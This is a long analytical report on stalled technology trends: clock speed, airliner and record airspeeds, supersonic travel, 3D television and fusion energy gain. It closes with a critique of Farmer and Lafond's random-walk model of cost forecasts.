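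Several cores can do more work for the same heat because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two and reduces both clock speed and voltage by 20%. Each core then uses $0.8 \times 0.8^2$, or about half, of the original power. Together, the two cores use about as much power as the original core and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

The gain depends on the software. A program in which each step depends on the one before can use only one core, so it runs 20% slower on the new chip. Programs had previously become faster whenever their users bought a new computer, but programmers now had to divide the work into parts that could run at the same time. Graphics chips, whose work divides easily, gained the most. In Sandia's comparison, a 0.73 GHz Nvidia graphics chip could do more than five times as many calculations per second as the 3.8 GHz POWER7.

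Growth in single-core performance slowed but did not stall. A chart by the computer scientist David Patterson, which Burger reproduces, shows the growth rate falling from 52% a year to 20%.

Clock speeds have risen slowly since 2005. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor released in 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, about 1.6 times the 3.8 GHz of 2005. Speeds therefore grew 2.6% a year, which doubles them every 27 years. If clock speed had kept growing at its 1991–2001 average of 35% a year, it would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2024.

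## Airliner speed and 3D television

Clock speed stalled mainly because of heat, even though customers would gladly have paid for faster processors. Airliner speed and 3D television stalled mainly because of cost and weak demand. Engineers built an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, but few airlines could make money from it. Manufacturers sold tens of millions of televisions that could show 3D pictures, a feature few viewers used for long.

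### Cruise speed since the 1930s

Cruise speed is the speed at which an airliner flies most of its route. It varies with altitude, load and how much fuel the airline is willing to burn, so the figures in the table are approximate.

| Airliner | Entered service | Engines | Cruise speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | Piston | 330 km/h |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1947 | Piston | 500 km/h |
| Douglas DC-7 | 1953 | Piston | 580 km/h |
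| Boeing 707 | 1958 | Jet | 900 km/h |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | Jet | 900 km/h |
| Concorde | 1976 | Jet | 2,150 km/h |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | Jet | 900 km/h |

From the DC-3 to the 707, cruise speed rose 2.7-fold in 22 years, or 4.7% a year, which doubles it about every 15 years. If that growth had continued, airliners in 2026 would cruise at about 20,000 km/h. But *When Technology Hits a Wall* (2026), a survey of stalled technologies by the consultancy Korn Ferry, estimates that a flight between New York and London takes perhaps half an hour less than the seven to eight hours it took in 1975.

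The growth before 1958 was only roughly exponential. Cruise speed rose by about 4% a year between the DC-3 and the DC-6, and by 2.5% a year between the DC-6 and the DC-7. Piston-engined airliners were nearing a speed limit, partly because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines, a successor technology, then raised cruise speed by more than half within five years. No later increase lasted, though a forecaster in 1958 might have taken this jump as the start of faster growth.

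### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record has a much longer and smoother history. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first recognised record in Paris in 1906, at 41 km/h. By May 1965 a Lockheed YF-12A had reached 3,332 km/h. The record had doubled about every nine years for almost six decades. Anyone who extended that trend in 1965 would have expected aircraft to reach 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit, by about 1993.

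In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, a US spy plane, raised the record by 6% to 3,530 km/h, and nobody has broken it since. As with clock speed, growth was fastest shortly before it stopped. It averaged 7.4% a year from 1906 to 1955, 10% from 1955 to 1965 and 0.5% from 1965 to 1976.

The smooth curve combines several engine types. Piston-engined aircraft held the official speed record until the Second World War, reaching 755 km/h in April 1939. The piston-engine record then almost stalled, and by 2017 a heavily modified wartime fighter had raised it to only 855 km/h, a gain of 13% in 78 years. This stall doesn't appear in the overall record because a jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised that record to 976 km/h in November 1945.

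Astral Codex Ten explains the curve as three or four generations of engine, each replaced when it reached its fundamental limits. That is broadly right, but the essay names the ramjet as the last generation, which "reached its limit at about 3500 km/h". A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to squeeze the incoming air, so it produces no thrust at a standstill. The SR-71 took off from ordinary runways under its own power, using J58 turbojets with afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust. At high speed, some air bypassed part of the compressor and went straight to the afterburner, so the engine behaved partly like a ramjet, which may explain the confusion.

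The correction matters because the essay suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the 3,500 km/h ceiling in advance. Ramjets in general have no such ceiling. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with a scramjet, a type of ramjet in which the air stays supersonic as the fuel burns. The piloted, rocket-powered X-15 had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Neither aircraft took off by itself, and neither counts towards the record for crewed jets. The 1976 record is therefore close to the limit of one kind of aircraft. The essay's other explanation, that nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop something better, fits the evidence more closely.

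The airspeed record kept rising for 18 years after airliner speed had levelled off. During those years a forecaster could have cited the record as proof that aircraft were still getting faster. This was true of military jets, but it was little help in predicting how fast passengers would travel.

### Why airliners stay below the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Sound travels at about 1,225 km/h near the ground, but only about 1,060 km/h in the cold air where jets cruise. An airliner cruising there at 900 km/h is therefore flying at Mach 0.85.

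Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can exceed the speed of sound while the aircraft is still below Mach 1. Shock waves then form on the wing, and drag, or air resistance, rises steeply. Swept-back wings and better wing shapes delay this rise, but on most airliners it begins around Mach 0.8 to 0.9.

Drag translates directly into fuel. In level flight the energy needed to travel a given distance is

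$$\frac{E}{d} = \frac{W}{(L/D)\,\eta}$$

where $W$ is the aircraft's weight, $L/D$ is the ratio of lift to drag, and $\eta$ is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so flying faster costs little extra fuel per kilometre as long as the lift-to-drag ratio holds up. Airlines want speed because it lets an aircraft and its crew make more trips. They therefore tend to fly close to the point where drag starts to climb, and the 707 was already there in 1958.

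Concorde's higher speed required much more fuel per passenger. A 747 produces about 17 times as much lift as drag, while Concorde at Mach 2 produced about seven times as much, so it needed 2.4 times as much thrust for each tonne of weight. It also weighed about twice as much per seat at take-off. Together these differences would mean nearly five times as much fuel per passenger, but Concorde's engines were more efficient at Mach 2, which offset some of the difference. The estimate agrees reasonably well with Korn Ferry's figures of about 16 passenger-miles per gallon for Concorde and 50 to 80 for a typical 747, a ratio of three to five.

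### The supersonic fleets that planners expected

In the 1960s many planners expected supersonic airliners to take over long routes. The US government began funding one in 1963, and its studies estimated a market for 500 by 1990. By late 1969, 26 airlines had reserved 122 of the supersonic aircraft Boeing was designing. Boeing placed the 747's cockpit above the main deck so that freight could load through the nose, partly because it expected supersonic aircraft to take most of the 747's passengers.

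Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before the company had completed a prototype. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months. Britain and France built Concorde, but just 14 entered commercial service, so the forecast of 500 supersonic airliners was about 35 times too high.

The Concorde fleet made fewer than 100,000 flights in 27 years, according to Korn Ferry. That is less than one flight per aircraft per day. A return ticket between New York and London cost about $12,000, and operating costs were more than 80% higher than a 747's. The fleet retired in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed everyone on board.

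Noise also limited where Concorde could fly. An aircraft above Mach 1 creates shock waves that merge on their way down and reach the ground as a loud crack, the sonic boom. The US banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973, after complaints of annoyance and damage from military flights, as Aerospace America recounts. Researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so regulators banned supersonic speed itself, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration's proposal to replace the ban.

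The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of cost. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which left manufacturers with fewer aircraft over which to spread their development costs. But Congress had stopped funding the American project two years earlier, and the ban left ocean crossings open. Concorde flew the busy, wealthy route between New York and London for most of its life and still attracted no airline customers beyond British Airways and Air France. Cheaper overland flights might have enlarged the market, but they probably would not have produced a fleet of 500.

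Forecasters in the 1960s could have foreseen much of this. They knew that drag rose near Mach 1 and that supersonic aircraft burned more fuel, and the US was already testing public reactions to sonic booms. They couldn't have known that oil prices would jump in 1973, which made supersonic aircraft even harder to sell. Their main error was to assume that passengers would keep paying for speed as they had when jets replaced propellers. Jets had cut journey times without a comparable rise in the cost per seat.

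### Supersonic flight in late 2026

The ban is still in force, but the US government intends to lift it. The June 2026 proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with close to 2 for Concorde. The FAA hopes to finish this rule, and another on noise around airports, by mid-2027, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). Congressman Nehls's office (2026) and Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) announced that a bill with the same aim had passed the House of Representatives in March and a Senate committee in July. The bill then went to the full Senate.

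One way to meet the limit is a technique called Mach cutoff, in which the boom bends back up into the atmosphere before it reaches the ground. It depends on weather and altitude, and works only up to roughly Mach 1.3. An airliner using it over land would fly perhaps 30% to 50% faster than today's jets, a much smaller gain than Concorde offered over the ocean.

Another approach is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves don't merge into a loud boom. NASA built the X-59 research aircraft to test this, and it first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, Aviation Week reported in *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

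The leading commercial project is Overture, a Mach 1.7 airliner from the American company Boom Supersonic. United and American Airlines have placed orders. Boom first ran the prototype core of its engine in November 2026. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes plans to use the same core in gas turbines that generate power for AI data centres. Boom had aimed to launch Overture by 2029, but United's chief executive said in October that this was "not going to happen" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

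If Overture enters service, it will end a gap of at least 25 years in supersonic passenger flight, though it will still be slower than Concorde was in 1976. One small fleet would raise the speed of the fastest airliner but leave the speed of a typical flight almost unchanged, so whether the stall has ended would depend on which speed is measured.

### The rise and end of 3D television

A 3D television shows each eye a slightly different picture, usually through special glasses, so that the image seems to have depth. Matsushita, now Panasonic, unveiled one in 1981, but a mass market began only in 2010, when the major manufacturers launched full ranges after the success of the 3D film *Avatar*. The market research company DisplaySearch published these worldwide shipments:

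| Year | Sets shipped | Increase on the year before | Ratio to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.26 million | | |
| 2011 | 24.14 million | 21.88 million | 10.7 |
| 2012 | 41.45 million | 17.31 million | 1.7 |

Manufacturers expected much more. A vice president in Samsung's display business predicted that televised sport would make demand soar within a couple of years. Samsung, LG, Sony and two other manufacturers planned for 3D sets to make up more than half of the televisions they supplied in 2012. The share across the whole industry that year was probably a little under a fifth. These statements were partly marketing, since the companies needed broadcasters and shops to believe that 3D would spread.

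Viewing of 3D television started to decline in late 2013. By 2016 only a few expensive models still offered 3D, and production ended that year. Shipments therefore fell from more than 40 million a year to almost nothing in about four years.

Shipments of 3D televisions never grew exponentially, since they rose almost 11-fold in 2011 but only 72% in 2012. If they had grown by the same factor again in 2012, manufacturers would have shipped about 258 million 3D sets, more than all the televisions sold worldwide that year. Large growth ratios are common just after a launch because the starting number is tiny, and they are almost no help in predicting later growth.

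A forecaster who expected the market to level off would not have done much better. The yearly increase was already shrinking in 2012, and a logistic curve through the three figures levels off at about 43 million sets a year. But a logistic curve has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through almost any three rising points of this kind, and the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The curve also can't turn downwards, so it would have predicted steady sales when the product was about to disappear.

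### Shipments and use

Shipment figures count the sets that leave a manufacturer, including those still in warehouses and shops, but they don't show whether anybody watches in 3D. People who buy a television nearly always use it, but they may not use every feature built into it, so shipments can be a much poorer guide to 3D viewing than to television use in general.

Manufacturers put 3D into their better sets, alongside internet connections and other extras. Common 3D designs needed a screen that refreshed at least 120 times a second, which many expensive sets already had for smoother motion, and some manufacturers sold the glasses separately. Buyers who wanted a large, sharp picture therefore often got 3D as well. Their purchases raised the sales figures for 3D televisions even if they never put the glasses on.

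The fate of the 3D channels is better evidence of what people wanted:

| Channel | Country or region | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxtel 3D | Australia | November 2010 | August 2013 |
| Viasat 3D | Nordic countries | December 2010 | January 2014 |
| 3net | United States | February 2011 | August 2014 |

Viasat blamed low interest from viewers, while Foxtel blamed a shortage of programmes after the BBC and the American sports network ESPN stopped making them in 2013. The two problems reinforced each other. Filming sport in 3D needed two lenses at every camera position, much more computing for on-screen graphics and slower cutting between views. Broadcasters had little reason to pay for this when few people watched. With fewer programmes, viewers had less reason to watch in 3D.

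3D television might have been more attractive without glasses, but no affordable glasses-free technology arrived in time. Toshiba sold a glasses-free set in 2011 that divided its picture among nine viewing angles. Its screen had about four times as many pixels as a standard high-definition set, but reviewers found its 3D picture less sharp than ordinary high definition. A glasses-free set from the Chinese manufacturer TCL cost about $20,000.

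A forecaster in 2011 could have asked how many hours a week owners watched in 3D, or how much more they would pay for 3D on an otherwise identical set. Those figures would have been more informative than another year of shipment data. The forecaster also had reason for caution because 3D films had boomed and faded in the early 1950s, and a revival in the 1980s had not lasted.

### What the two stalls have in common

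Both forecasts relied on an easily counted number and assumed that demand would follow. Supersonic planners cited airline reservations, most of which did not commit the airlines to buy. Television manufacturers cited shipments, although most buyers had not chosen their sets for the 3D. Both figures measured interest before customers had to pay the full cost or decide whether to keep using the product.

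The airspeed trend rested on decades of measured improvement in aircraft performance, across two World Wars and a change of engine. 3D television had only three years of sales figures, which did not measure whether the picture was improving. Even the longer record did not show that a stall was coming, because it contained no information about what the next doubling would cost or who would want it.

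The two cases also belong in different places when somebody counts how often exponential trends stall:

| Series | Was it ever exponential? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Roughly, from 1906 to 1965 | Almost flat after 1965, and unbroken since 1976 |
| Airliner cruise speed | Only loosely, from 1936 to 1958 | Flat since 1958, apart from Concorde |
| 3D television shipments | No | Rose for at least two years, then fell to almost nothing by the end of 2016 |
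| 3D viewing | Unknown, for lack of yearly figures | Declined from late 2013 |
| 3D channels | No, since there were only a few | Opened from 2010 and mostly closed by 2014 |

The airspeed record is a clear example of a stalled exponential. 3D television is better evidence about new products, especially those that buyers soon abandon. Woo and Magee's sample left out such short-lived products. Counting 3D television as a stalled exponential would make exponential trends look more fragile than they are.

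## Fusion energy

Some stalls end, although the airspeed record has stood since 1976. The record for energy gain in a fusion experiment stood for almost 24 years, from 1997 to 2021, and then rose more than sixfold in under four years. Tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped machines, set the 1997 record and have not beaten it since. A laboratory using lasers broke it in 2021, although its results had been far worse than the tokamaks' only a few years earlier.

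Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most experiments aim to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse under the least extreme conditions. The fuel must still reach about 100 million °C, which makes it a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to keep this plasma away from its walls. In laser fusion, a very short pulse crushes a peppercorn-sized target, and the fuel fuses before it can fly apart.

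### The triple product and energy gain

A fusion plasma has to be hot, dense and slow to lose its heat. The triple product combines these requirements in one number:

$$n \times T \times \tau_E$$

Here $n$ is the number of ions (charged nuclei) per cubic metre and $T$ is their temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The energy confinement time, $\tau_E$, is the time in seconds the plasma takes to lose as much heat as it contains.

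Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collected the ion density, temperature and confinement time for dozens of experiments. In October 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, reached $3.3\times10^{19}$ ions per cubic metre at 28 keV, with a confinement time of 0.51 seconds. The product of these three values, called the triple product, is about $4.7\times10^{20}$ m⁻³ keV s.

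The Lawson criterion, which the British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955, gives the temperature and the minimum product of density and confinement time needed for ignition. At ignition, fusion reactions heat the plasma as fast as it loses heat. For deuterium and tritium in an idealised, uniform plasma, ignition requires a triple product of at least $2.9\times10^{21}$, about six times JET's value.

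Scientific energy gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that the heating system or laser delivers. JET's 1997 run produced about 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63, which is short of the breakeven gain of 1. Its triple product nevertheless exceeded $4.6\times10^{20}$, the value sufficient for breakeven in the idealised calculation. That calculation assumes a uniform plasma at 14 keV, while JET's was much hotter at the centre and cooler towards the edge. The triple product is therefore only a rough guide to gain.

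### The records by date

The table gives selected tokamak records from Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), which updates their earlier data.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | $2.0\times10^{16}$ | |
| 1978 | Alcator A, US | $2.4\times10^{19}$ | 11 months |
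| 1991 | JET, Europe | $6.1\times10^{20}$ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR, US | $7.9\times10^{20}$ | 9 years |

The record triple product rose about 39,000-fold over the whole period, doubling every 1.7 years on average. Growth slowed well before it stopped, whereas clock speed and airspeed grew fastest shortly before they stalled. No tokamak in the 2025 data has beaten TFTR's value. ITER's *FUSION ENERGY* instead credits JT-60, a Japanese tokamak, with the highest triple product, probably because the Japanese team calculated confinement time differently. Wurzel and Hsu converted both machines' results to one definition.

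Stellarators, which confine plasma with twisted magnetic coils, kept improving during the tokamaks' pause. Germany's W7-AS reached $1.5\times10^{19}$ in 2002, and its successor, W7-X, reached $6.2\times10^{19}$ in 2017, a fourfold gain in 15 years. Tokamaks had passed that level by 1984.

The records for energy gain include the laser results from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a US government laboratory in California:

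| Date | Machine | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | JET | 0.12 |
| May 1994 | TFTR | 0.28 |
| October 1997 | JET | 0.63 |
| August 2021 | NIF | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | NIF | 1.51 |
| July 2023 | NIF | 1.89 |
| February 2024 | NIF | 2.36 |
| February 2025 | NIF | 2.44 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 4.13 |

The gap between 1997 and 2021 is close to the 21-year average of the plateaus that AI Impacts collected.

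### The comparison with Moore's law

Physicists sometimes compare fusion's progress with Moore's law. In *Fusion Turns Up the Heat*, a 2022 commentary on the NIF results, Zepf writes that the number of transistors on a chip had grown nearly a million-fold in 50 years and that the triple product had "grown just as fast". Zepf cites no data for the claim, but readers can check it against Wurzel and Hsu's tables.

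| Starting point | End point | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tokamak in 1969 | Best tokamak in 1995 | 39,000-fold | 1.7 years |
| Best tokamak in 1969 | Best tokamak in 2022 | 39,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| Best tokamak in 1972 | Best laser result by 2022 | 70,000-fold | 3.1 years |
| Best tokamak in 1969 | Best laser result by 2022 | 850,000-fold | 2.7 years |

Tokamaks improved faster than Moore's law until 1995. The series shows a nearly million-fold increase only if it starts in 1969 and switches from tokamaks to lasers. Starting in 1972 makes the increase a twelfth as large, because tokamaks improved so quickly in those three years. The laser figures also depend on how confinement time is defined, and would be a third as high under the definition in Wurzel and Hsu's earlier paper.

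The triple-product curve clearly splices together results from tokamaks and laser facilities, which are not equivalent even when their triple products are. The best triple product at NIF, a laser facility, was 36 times the 1997 value from JET, a tokamak. NIF reached it in August 2017 with a gain of only 0.03, a twentieth of JET's. About 90% of a tokamak's heating reaches the fuel, compared with around 1% of the laser energy at a facility like NIF. Splicing the results hides the tokamak stall and doesn't show that fusion was any closer to breakeven.

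### Why tokamaks stopped setting records

Wurzel (2019) explains in *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* that larger tokamaks hold their heat for longer, which raises both the triple product and the cost. By the end of the 1990s, improving substantially on JET and TFTR required a much more expensive machine. Governments pooled their efforts in ITER, an international tokamak in southern France that will cost more than $25 billion. The US National Academies noted that the partners' research programmes had focused on preparing for ITER for more than a decade.

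Researchers had mostly stopped trying to break the record with existing machines, so its flatness doesn't show that tokamaks had reached a physical limit. JET's final deuterium-tritium campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, tested long pulses and ways of running ITER. One run released 69 megajoules, more than any earlier fusion experiment, but at a gain of only 0.37. A series of records can go flat because nobody is funding an attempt, as happened with the airspeed record after 1976.

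Concentrating on one machine also meant that its delays held up the whole field. The partners who signed the ITER agreement in 2006 planned a first plasma for 2016 and later moved it to 2025. The more important goal is to produce ten times as much fusion power as heating power. Wurzel and Hsu's 2021 paper projected these high-gain results for 2035, and their 2025 update projected them for 2039, which was again 14 years away.

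ITER's construction is now going well. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Europe had delivered its last piece of the plasma chamber. The seventh section went in on 25–26 November, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This is good evidence about assembly, but it doesn't make up for the earlier delays, and years of work and testing remain before the high-gain experiments.

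A smaller tokamak may reach nearly the same triple product before ITER does. SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, should reach $6.2\times10^{21}$, compared with ITER's projected $7.4\times10^{21}$. Its designers expect it to confine heat for about a fifth as long as ITER, but at four times the density. If SPARC works, the next step will not have required a machine as large as ITER. SPARC's date has also slipped, from 2025 in the first paper to 2027 in the update.

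### How lasers ended the stall

NIF reached breakeven in December 2022, although it had not looked likely to break records in the 2010s. Its gain rose from just under 0.01 in September 2013 to 0.03 in August 2017, doubling about every two years, and was no higher in November 2019. A forecaster extending the 2013–2017 trend would have expected breakeven in about 2027, or later still, if ever, after treating the next two years as a stall.

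The gain jumped because ignition is a threshold. The laser supplies most of the heat below it, but above it the fusion reactions heat the fuel, which speeds up the reactions, and burning spreads into the colder fuel around the centre. A small improvement near the threshold can therefore multiply the energy released. NIF's gain rose from 0.09 in February 2021 to 0.69 in August with no increase in laser energy. According to Zepf, the changes behind this rise included smaller openings for the laser beams, more energy towards the end of each pulse, and rounder, more uniform fuel capsules.

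NIF's August 2021 shot had a slightly lower triple product than the 2017 record shot, although its gain was more than 20 times higher. Ignition made the fuel hotter but also blew it apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stopped using the triple product to track laser fusion beyond ignition.

Some forecasts got this right. Wurzel and Hsu's first paper said that NIF might pass breakeven in the 2020s. Zepf expected breakeven "within the next couple of years", and NIF reached it four months later. Both forecasts came after the August 2021 result, when NIF was already close, so they are weak evidence that anyone in 2015 could have predicted when the stall would end.

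The stall has ended for fusion as a whole but not for tokamaks, which still have no new record in the 2025 data. It ended because governments had funded a second approach that faced different obstacles and was not slowed by the delays to ITER.

### From physics records to power plants

The triple product measures one requirement for a power plant, much as a benchmark measures one part of what an AI system must do to be useful. Wurzel puts the level needed for a plant at about $5\times10^{21}$. Tokamaks still haven't reached that level, although their average growth from 1969 to 1995, if extended, would have taken them there by about 2000. NIF passed it in 2014 while still far from breakeven, so even someone who forecast the triple product correctly could have badly misjudged how close fusion was to a working power plant.

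Breakeven is not enough for a power plant either, because scientific gain ignores the electricity that the laser or heating system uses. Suppose a plant's lasers turn 10% of their electricity into light, and its generators turn 40% of the resulting heat into electricity. The fraction of its electricity that the plant gets back is

$$0.4 \times 0.1 \times (Q+1)$$

where $Q$ is the scientific gain and the added 1 counts the laser's own energy, which also ends up as heat. At NIF's record gain of 4.13, the plant would recover only about a fifth of the electricity that its lasers used. It would need a gain of 24 just to power them, and Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical laser plant needs about 100. Tokamak heating is more efficient, so they put the figure for magnetic fusion at about 20.

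A laser fusion plant might have to fire ten times a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). By May 2025, NIF had achieved eight shots above breakeven in total. Any plant that burns deuterium and tritium needs materials that survive intense radiation and a way to make its own tritium, which is scarce in nature. It also has to sell electricity at a competitive price. Progress on the triple product is almost no help in predicting how long these tasks will take.

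By September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility used, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). Fusion start-ups still raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of the year. Most fusion companies in a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service expect a commercially viable plant by 2035, and some expect one before 2030. In 2020, an expert committee advising the US Department of Energy recommended that the government prepare for a pilot plant by the 2040s.

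*Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and TAE Technologies all promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable* (Worrall, 2026) reports a delay at Helion, though the article appeared on a partisan blog. Commonwealth Fusion Systems published design papers in June that it says "confirm" that its planned ARC plant would produce more electricity than it consumes. Some researchers replied that such predictions need results from a working reactor, which SPARC, the company's demonstration reactor, has yet to provide.

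## What large samples of technology trends show

Clock speed, airliner speed, 3D television and fusion are well-known cases partly because they stalled, so we need larger samples to estimate how often trends stall. The most careful study finds that forecasters can extend past cost trends reasonably well for about a decade, with wide margins of error, but it left out technologies that had not clearly improved overall. A rougher count of plateaus implies that 1% to 4% of ongoing trends stall each year, depending on how long a plateau must last to count.

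### A random walk with drift

*How predictable is technological progress?* examines the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and acrylic fibre. Farmer and Lafond treat each cost as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$, the drift, is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The drift is negative when costs are falling. Without shocks, the cost would fall exponentially.

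Suppose a technology costs 20% more this year than its trend line implies. A forecaster who trusts the line expects the cost to return to it. Under the random walk model, the deviation is permanent, so a forecaster starts from this year's actual cost and expects the usual yearly fall from there. Farmer and Lafond found that this second method gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

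To forecast $h$ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the last $m$ years and multiply it by $h$. The forecast can miss because a few years of data give the wrong drift, or because new shocks push the cost off course. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

in units of the squared yearly standard deviation, which measures how much a technology's yearly changes vary. The $h$ in the brackets comes from new shocks and the $h^2/m$ from the misjudged drift. The fraction in front allows for the forecaster having to estimate the standard deviation from the same few years.

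For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the formula gives $2 \times (10 + 20) = 60$. The typical error is the square root of this, about 7.7 yearly standard deviations. With 16 yearly changes, it falls to about 4.3. More data can't reduce it below about 3.2, because ten years of new shocks alone contribute that much.

The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. Extending that trend for ten years predicts a 2.7-fold fall in cost. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which is larger than the predicted fall. Using 16 yearly changes reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.9.

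Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict, because their yearly changes varied more. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line to this relationship. Combined with the error formula, it implies that a ten-year forecast from 16 yearly changes is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 if costs have been falling by 10% a year, and by a factor of 5.9 if they have been falling by 40%. But in both cases the technology typically reaches the predicted cost three and a half to four years early or late.

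### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at a past date. They used every run of six consecutive yearly costs in each series to forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the results with the recorded costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The simple model assumes that shocks are independent, while in the data good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter for this tendency, with the same value for every technology. It raises the typical predicted ten-year errors from 7.7 and 4.3 yearly standard deviations to roughly 10 and 6. They chose the value to match the observed errors, so agreement in overall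 size is expected. It is more impressive that one value worked for almost every forecast length from one year to 20.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. Using more than 16 would have excluded over two thirds of the technologies. The improvement is evidence that rates of progress are fairly stable, because if they changed often, adding older data would tend to make forecasts worse.

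For forecasts of up to 11 years, the errors showed no clear bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Either stalls or gradual slowdowns could explain this, and the evidence is thin. Of the 53 technologies, 26 have data series long enough to test a ten-year forecast and only nine have series long enough to test a 20-year one. US milk prices, with 79 years of data, account for a fifth of all the forecasts, although giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall results.

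Energy forecasts, by contrast, have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels, according to Wagenvoort (2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis. The tendency towards slower progress in the cost data therefore justifies caution about long extrapolations, but not lowering every forecast of progress.

The results probably don't depend much on using time as the predictor. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the hindcasts for 51 products using Wright's law. Its forecasts were only about as accurate as those based on time, even though the researchers supplied the true figures for later production. The accuracy was similar because production had mostly grown exponentially.

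The random walk model has no separate event for a stall, so it treats a halt in falling costs as a run of bad shocks. Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to become more than 80% cheaper between 2013 and 2030, but they also gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That 5% is based on the size of past shocks and doesn't account for a known obstacle, such as the heat that stopped clock speed from rising.

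### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. They dropped the other 13 because they wanted to study improving technologies. The 13 include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, as well as crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines.

This selection rule uses information a forecaster would not have had. Suppose a cost falls by 5% a year for ten years and then rises by 5% a year for ten. A forecaster at the halfway point would have predicted a further fall and been badly wrong. But the cost ends up about where it began, so the technology fails the test and the bad forecast never enters the results.

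The test does not remove every stall. A cost that fell for 20 years and then stayed flat for five would probably pass, and Farmer and Lafond mention several clear breaks in the trends they kept. Not all of the 13 trends they dropped, out of 66, had stalled. Crude oil had no downward trend to begin with, and Brazilian ethanol was getting cheaper by about 5% a year, but too erratically to pass.

To check whether their choice of data mattered, Farmer and Lafond randomly removed about half of the 53 technologies and recalculated the errors, repeating this 10,000 times. The errors grew with forecast length in the same way each time, so a handful of unusual technologies can't be responsible for the result. They cite this as evidence that the results are "not sensitive to what is included and what is omitted". But every random half came from technologies that had already passed the test for improvement,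 so the check could not show how restoring the 13 excluded technologies would change the results.

Chemicals and metals account for 39 of the 53 series, and the many chemical series that end by 1972 can't include any later stalls.

These gaps weaken the study as evidence that falling costs usually keep falling, because it excluded technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen overall. They affect the error formula less, since it also works when the drift is zero, as with the price of coal, which has followed a random walk without drift for about 150 years. Restoring the 13 technologies might barely change how errors grow with time, but more of the forecasts would probably be too optimistic. A forecaster can reasonably use the formula as a minimum for the uncertainty in a cost forecast, but needs other evidence to estimate the chance of a stall.

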